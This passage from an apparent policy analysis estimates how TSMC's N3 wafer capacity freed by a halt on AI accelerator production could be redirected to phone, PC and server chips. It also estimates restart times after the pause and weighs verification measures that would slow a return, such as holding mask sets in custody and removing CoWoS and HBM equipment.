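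| | All AI chips stop | Only accelerators stop |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers freed per month | 155,000 | 116,000 |
| N3 wafers freed per year | 1.86 million | 1.39 million |
| Equivalent phone processors per year | 910 million | 680 million |

The lower case probably wouldn't last long, because demand for the other chips would soon fall too.

#### From wafers to phone processors

The number of whole dies on a wafer depends on the area of the die, A, and the usable diameter of the wafer, d:

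dies per wafer = π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives an upper limit on the number of dies, and the subtracted term accounts for incomplete dies around the edge. Epoch AI allows for 3 millimeters of unusable edge, which makes d 294 millimeters.

A phone processor of 100 square millimeters is about the size of Apple's recent iPhone chips. The formula gives 679 − 65 = 614 dies per wafer. If 80% of them work, the wafer yields about 490 good processors, and 1.86 million wafers yield about 910 million. (Small dies should be near the top of Epoch AI's range for yields.)

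Qualcomm's and MediaTek's best phone chips are about a quarter larger. At 125 square millimeters, the same wafers would make about 720 million processors.

### How many wafers phones, PCs and servers could use

People buy about 1.2 billion phones a year. The 437,000 wafers for phones in 2026 would make about 214 million processors, enough for fewer than one in five of those phones.

The table shows how many N3 wafers each market would need if every device used N3. The sales figures are round numbers for recent years, the silicon per device is an assumption, and the yield is 80% throughout.

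| Product | Annual sales | Silicon per device | N3 wafers a month if every device used N3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 1.2 billion | 100 mm² | 204,000 |
| PCs | 270 million | 150 mm² | 71,000 |
| Server CPUs | 25 million | 800 mm², in eight dies | 34,000 |

If all of the world's new phones, PCs and servers used N3 processors, they would need 309,000 wafers a month, and a halt would free enough for half of them. Actual demand for N3 would be far lower, because most phones are too cheap for an N3 processor, the best ones are moving to N2, and Intel makes many PC and server processors in its own fabs.

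Civilian customers' purchases in 2026 are a better guide to the first year. N3 capacity averaged roughly 150,000 wafers a month, and non-AI chips took about 60,000 of these (40%). Phones accounted for 36,000. Even if the other 24,000 had all been used for PC chips, they would have supplied only about a third of the PCs sold.

(These figures imply that AI used about 1.1 million N3 wafers in 2026. An estimate based on phone wafers alone gives only 650,000, because it assumes that phones took the entire non-AI share.)

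In 2027, civilian customers would have 14% of 180,000 wafers a month, or about 25,000. If they returned to their 2026 orders after a halt, they would take another 35,000 a month. Apple's decision would matter most, since it and Nvidia are the dominant customers for TSMC's advanced capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

A full return is unlikely because the halt would free N2 wafers too. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) describes AI customers moving to both N3 and N2. If phone makers got all 100,000 N2 wafers a month, they could make about 590 million processors a year, more than enough for every expensive phone. They would then need N3 mainly for older models and cheaper phones. Consumer demand was also weak before any halt. 张 reports that in October 2026 TSMC said it was planning cautiously for 2027 because component prices were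 hurting sales of consumer devices.

#### Server CPUs

Cloud companies have the money to buy more server CPUs, but some of the current demand for these chips comes from AI agents. Nearly all the companies designing CPUs for AI data centers are TSMC customers, according to Wei.

A halt would eliminate most orders for host CPUs, but CPUs that run software tools for AI agents would still be needed. Chiam and colleagues expect data centers to need gradually more CPUs per GPU. With a fixed stock of GPUs, the number of CPUs in use would grow only as fast as that ratio, for example by 10% a year if the ratio rose 10% a year. Before the halt, the number of GPUs was growing rapidly as well.

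Some CPUs also support reinforcement learning, a training method in which AI systems practice tasks and learn from the results. If governments banned large training runs as well as new accelerators, demand for these CPUs would shrink too.

Replacing old servers is a more dependable source of orders. Chiam and colleagues expected cloud companies and other businesses to start replacing theirs in 2026 and continue for several years. Those orders don't depend on new accelerators, and memory for the servers would be cheaper during a halt.

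If data center owners bought a quarter more CPUs than usual and foundries made all the extra CPUs on N3, the extra CPUs would use about 8,500 wafers a month. But lost AI orders could cancel out that increase.

#### The first year and after

Adding these together gives a rough range for the first year:

| Source of demand | Low estimate, wafers a month | High estimate, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
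| Phones and PCs | 18,000 | 35,000 |
| Server CPUs | 0 | 8,500 |
| Cars | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | About 19,000 | About 45,000 |

The low estimate assumes that phone and PC makers resume half of the N3 orders they gave up after 2026. The low and high estimates come to 12% and 29% of the freed wafers. N3 lines would be about 25% to 39% full, including the wafers civilian customers were already buying. By comparison, about two thirds of TSMC's N7 capacity was still in use at its low point in 2023.

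At $20,000 each, the freed wafers would have earned TSMC about $37 billion a year, or roughly a fifth of its expected 2026 revenue. Civilian orders would replace $5 billion to $11 billion of that, and less if TSMC had to lower its prices. Redirection would reduce a claim for compensation but wouldn't come close to eliminating it.

Cheaper phones could later use much of the idle capacity. Moving 400 million of them a year to N3 would take 68,000 wafers a month. TSMC would have to cut its prices sharply, because an N3 processor costs its designer about $41 at $20,000 a wafer. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and if N3 earned that average margin, a wafer would cost TSMC about $6,700 to make, or $14 per processor. Much of that is depreciation, which TSMC has to record even if the machines stand idle, so it might accept an even lower price. However, older lines would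 lose the work of making these phones' processors, so part of the idle capacity would just move to those lines.

TSMC's expansion would also make redirection harder each year. On the July call, an analyst said TSMC had projected that N2 capacity would grow about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and Wei replied that the figure was now higher. At 70% a year, 100,000 wafers a month would become 289,000 by the end of 2028. That is enough for 1.7 billion phone processors a year, more than the number of phones sold, even without any N3 wafers. If the pause lasted several years, governments would have to stop some of this construction or accept that many new lines would have no customers.

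### The switch to civilian chips

| Time after the halt | Event |
|---|---|
| First weeks | Foundries start more wafers of existing phone, PC and server chips |
| 3 to 4 months | The last accelerator wafers leave the fab, if governments let foundries finish them |
| 4 to 5 months | The first additional phone processors come out of packaging, and additional ordinary DRAM starts to arrive |
| 5 to 7 months | Packaging companies finish the last accelerators |
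| 1 to 2 years | Civilian designs that were close to tape-out at the start reach volume production |
| 2 to 3 years | New designs begun after the halt reach volume production |

Unfinished wafers would be the most urgent problem. About 155,000 AI wafers would start production each month and spend three to four months in the fab, so 465,000 to 620,000 would be in production when the halt began. Foundries couldn't turn them into phone chips, because their first layers would already follow the accelerator's design.

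If a quarter of these wafers were for host CPUs and networking, the rest could make roughly 5 million to 12 million Rubins, assuming 15 to 25 GPUs per wafer and enough memory for all of them. Scrapping all the unfinished wafers would destroy $9 billion to $12 billion worth at full price. Governments could let foundries finish them and store the dies under guard, but the dies would then be available for a quick restart.

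Existing civilian chip designs could quickly take over the freed capacity. TSMC already moves N3 capacity between customers as their plans change. Chen reports, for example, that Amazon's chip unit received more N3 capacity after expanding its AI chip tape-outs. In a halt, governments would also have to settle what AI companies owed for wafers they had promised to buy.

Memory would be a smaller obstacle than it seems. Replacing a phone's older processor with an N3 one requires no extra DRAM. Even 910 million additional phones with 12 GB each would need about 87 billion gigabits, less than the 105 billion that converting all HBM production might add.

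Testing and packaging could limit the pace more. At 45,000 extra wafers a month, packaging companies would have to handle about 22 million more phone-sized chips, compared with about 18 million N3 phone processors a month in 2026. The idle CoWoS lines couldn't do this work without new equipment.

New designs would arrive too late to help in a one-year pause.

### The return to accelerators

How soon the first accelerators appeared after a pause would depend mainly on what was in storage. The table compares pauses of one and five years, assuming that companies kept their equipment and the masks for their old designs.

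| Starting point | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators in storage | Days | Days |
| Finished dies and HBM in storage | About 10 weeks | 3 to 6 months |
| HBM in storage but no dies | 5 to 7 months | 7 to 12 months |
| Neither dies nor HBM in storage | About 8 months | 10 to 15 months |
| Full volume | 12 to 15 months | 2 to 3 years |

The estimates of when the first chips would arrive after a one-year pause come from adding up the time each production step takes. If companies had to make everything from scratch, HBM would take at least 26 weeks and packaging another eight. The total of about eight months is close to the nine months Huang gave for the H20. The other estimates are much less certain, because no company has ever restarted this whole supply chain after a long shutdown.

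Civilian orders would hardly delay a return to AI production. With its N3 lines 25% to 39% full, TSMC would have unused capacity for 110,000 to 135,000 wafers a month. That is 71% to 87% of what AI used before the halt, so TSMC could restart most AI production without taking wafers from phone makers. If cheaper phones had filled the lines by the third year, TSMC would have to wait for the phone makers' contracts to end or pay to get out of them.

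Memory would probably be the main constraint on volume. In 2026, Samsung planned to expand its HBM capacity by about 80,000 wafers a month over a year. If it returned its converted lines to HBM at that rate, it would need about three years to get back to the 250,000 a month recently estimated for 2027. It could go faster if it had kept the machines for making vias and stacking dies, because it would mostly be restarting equipment it already owned.

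After a five-year pause, a lack of technicians and spare parts could slow the restart, and chip companies would want to sell products newer than Rubin. If governments allowed design work during the pause, companies could have new designs ready to tape out on the day it ended. Otherwise they would probably make Rubins for two or three years while engineers designed the next generation.

### Whether to keep the fabs in working order

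The main argument for redirection is that it makes a pause cheaper to continue, so Taiwan would have less reason to press for an early end. It could also help keep chip production concentrated. Barnett warns that new production would become much harder to track if the supply chain spread out, and a foundry in financial trouble might sell its idle machines to anyone who could use them.

The argument against redirecting capacity is that a working fab shortens breakout time. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) define breakout time as the time an actor would need to carry out a prohibited AI activity. They ask how far a violator could expand chip production if it were a very high priority, for example if a government gave TSMC a $1 trillion contract, about 16 times the company's capital budget for 2026.

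A closed fab is also easier to verify than a working one, which needs inspectors inside. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests confirming a shutdown with satellite images and electricity monitoring.

Both sides could overestimate how much redirection changes. Unless governments also banned N3 chips for phones and PCs, the lines would keep making about 25,000 civilian wafers a month, enough to keep a core of engineers in practice and the process working. Redirection would add 19,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, which would keep more machines running but make little difference to how soon the first accelerator wafers came out.

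Phone chips might not keep the process good enough for accelerators, however. In a simple model, the share of dies without a defect is:

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 90% of 100-square-millimeter phone chips would be free of defects, compared with 44% of dies the size of an H100's. If the fab became a little less careful and the rate rose to 0.15, the defect-free share would fall to 86% for the phone chips and 30% for the larger dies. Designers can save many faulty accelerators by switching off the damaged parts, so the real loss would be smaller. Still, a fab that had made only phone chips for several years might need months to restore its accelerator yields.

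TSMC could reduce the cost of inspections by moving all its civilian N3 work into a few buildings and closing the rest. TechNode describes the Fab 18 complex in Tainan as TSMC's main N3 production site, so most of the lines would be in one place, at least until the new fabs in Arizona and Japan opened. Inspectors could monitor the closed buildings with satellites and power meters.

### Measures that would slow the return

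Governments could take measures that would slow a restart of accelerator production while letting the fabs run. The table gives rough estimates of how much time each measure would add.

| Measure | Extra time to first new accelerators | Extra time to full volume | Effect on civilian chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving freed N3 lines idle | None to a few weeks | Several months | Smaller supply |
| Holding accelerator mask sets in custody | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 3 months | None |
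| Signing long civilian contracts | None | None to several months | Guaranteed supply |
| Removing CoWoS equipment | Several months | 1 to 3 years | Small |
| Removing HBM stacking equipment | Several months | 1 to 3 years | Small |
| Dismantling N3 fabs | 1.6 to 5 years | Longer | Severe |

Idling the lines would save TSMC the cost of materials and some power, but the company would lose the income from civilian chips and still have to pay for the machines. In return, governments would get a somewhat slower ramp when production restarted, because staff would leave and engineers would have to test each machine before using it again. If the machines stayed connected and maintained, the delay might be short.

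Inspectors could lock up the masks for every accelerator, which would cost almost nothing and would not affect civilian production. But TSMC makes its own masks, and anyone with the design files could order another set. Locking up the masks would work better if inspectors also monitored the mask shop, where a new set of accelerator masks would be an early sign of a violation. A government that openly left the agreement could take the original masks back.

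**Civilian contracts.** Long contracts for civilian chips would slow a restart only if those chips filled the production lines, which is unlikely in the first two years. Courts or governments would also have to enforce the contracts. If the pause ended by agreement, AI companies could pay phone makers to give up their contracts. A government that broke the pause agreement would probably ignore them. The contracts are more useful for guaranteeing TSMC an income than for limiting breakout.

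**Packaging and memory equipment.** Barnett and Scher ask which bottlenecks in the supply chain are specific to AI. CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are the clearest examples, so removing the equipment for CoWoS and HBM stacking would hurt AI far more than phones or PCs.

TSMC's past expansion is a rough guide to how long replacing the CoWoS lines would take. In Epoch AI's figures, capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 100,000 at the end of 2026, an increase of less than 30,000 a year. At that rate, rebuilding 100,000 wafers a month of capacity from nothing would take more than three years. It would probably take less time than that, because TSMC now has the buildings and knows how to run the process, and a government in a hurry could pay more. But the capacity to be replaced is also growing, and 정 reports that 260,000 wafers a month by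 the end of 2028 is under discussion.

This measure would fail if it covered only TSMC. Intel, ASE and Amkor can also package accelerators, and designers could turn to chips with ordinary graphics memory and conventional packaging. China would have to accept similar limits because, as Scher and colleagues note, it has its own emerging supply chain for AI chips. Governments would also have to control stored HBM, because half a year's supply could keep accelerator production going while memory makers reinstalled their stacking machines.

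The result would depend on what happened to the machines. If companies stored them nearby under seal, they could restart them within months. Destroying them would delay a restart longer, but it would cost more and be hard to reverse if the pause proved unnecessary. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which would make it harder to move the machines to a secret plant.

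**Dismantled fabs.** *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020 that took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimates that building a fab takes three to five years. The longer estimate is more realistic for N3 because the study includes many older and simpler fabs. Dismantling fabs would delay a restart the most, but it would also destroy the capacity that redirection is meant to preserve, and a violator could still use any remaining N5 or N2 fabs.

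The best choice depends on how long the pause should last. Barnett and Scher expect a short pause first, while governments prepare for a moratorium that could last years or decades. During the short pause, governments could redirect as much capacity as the market would absorb, lock up the masks, and seal the CoWoS and HBM stacking machines in place. They could put off deciding whether to remove the machines until they knew if a long moratorium would follow.
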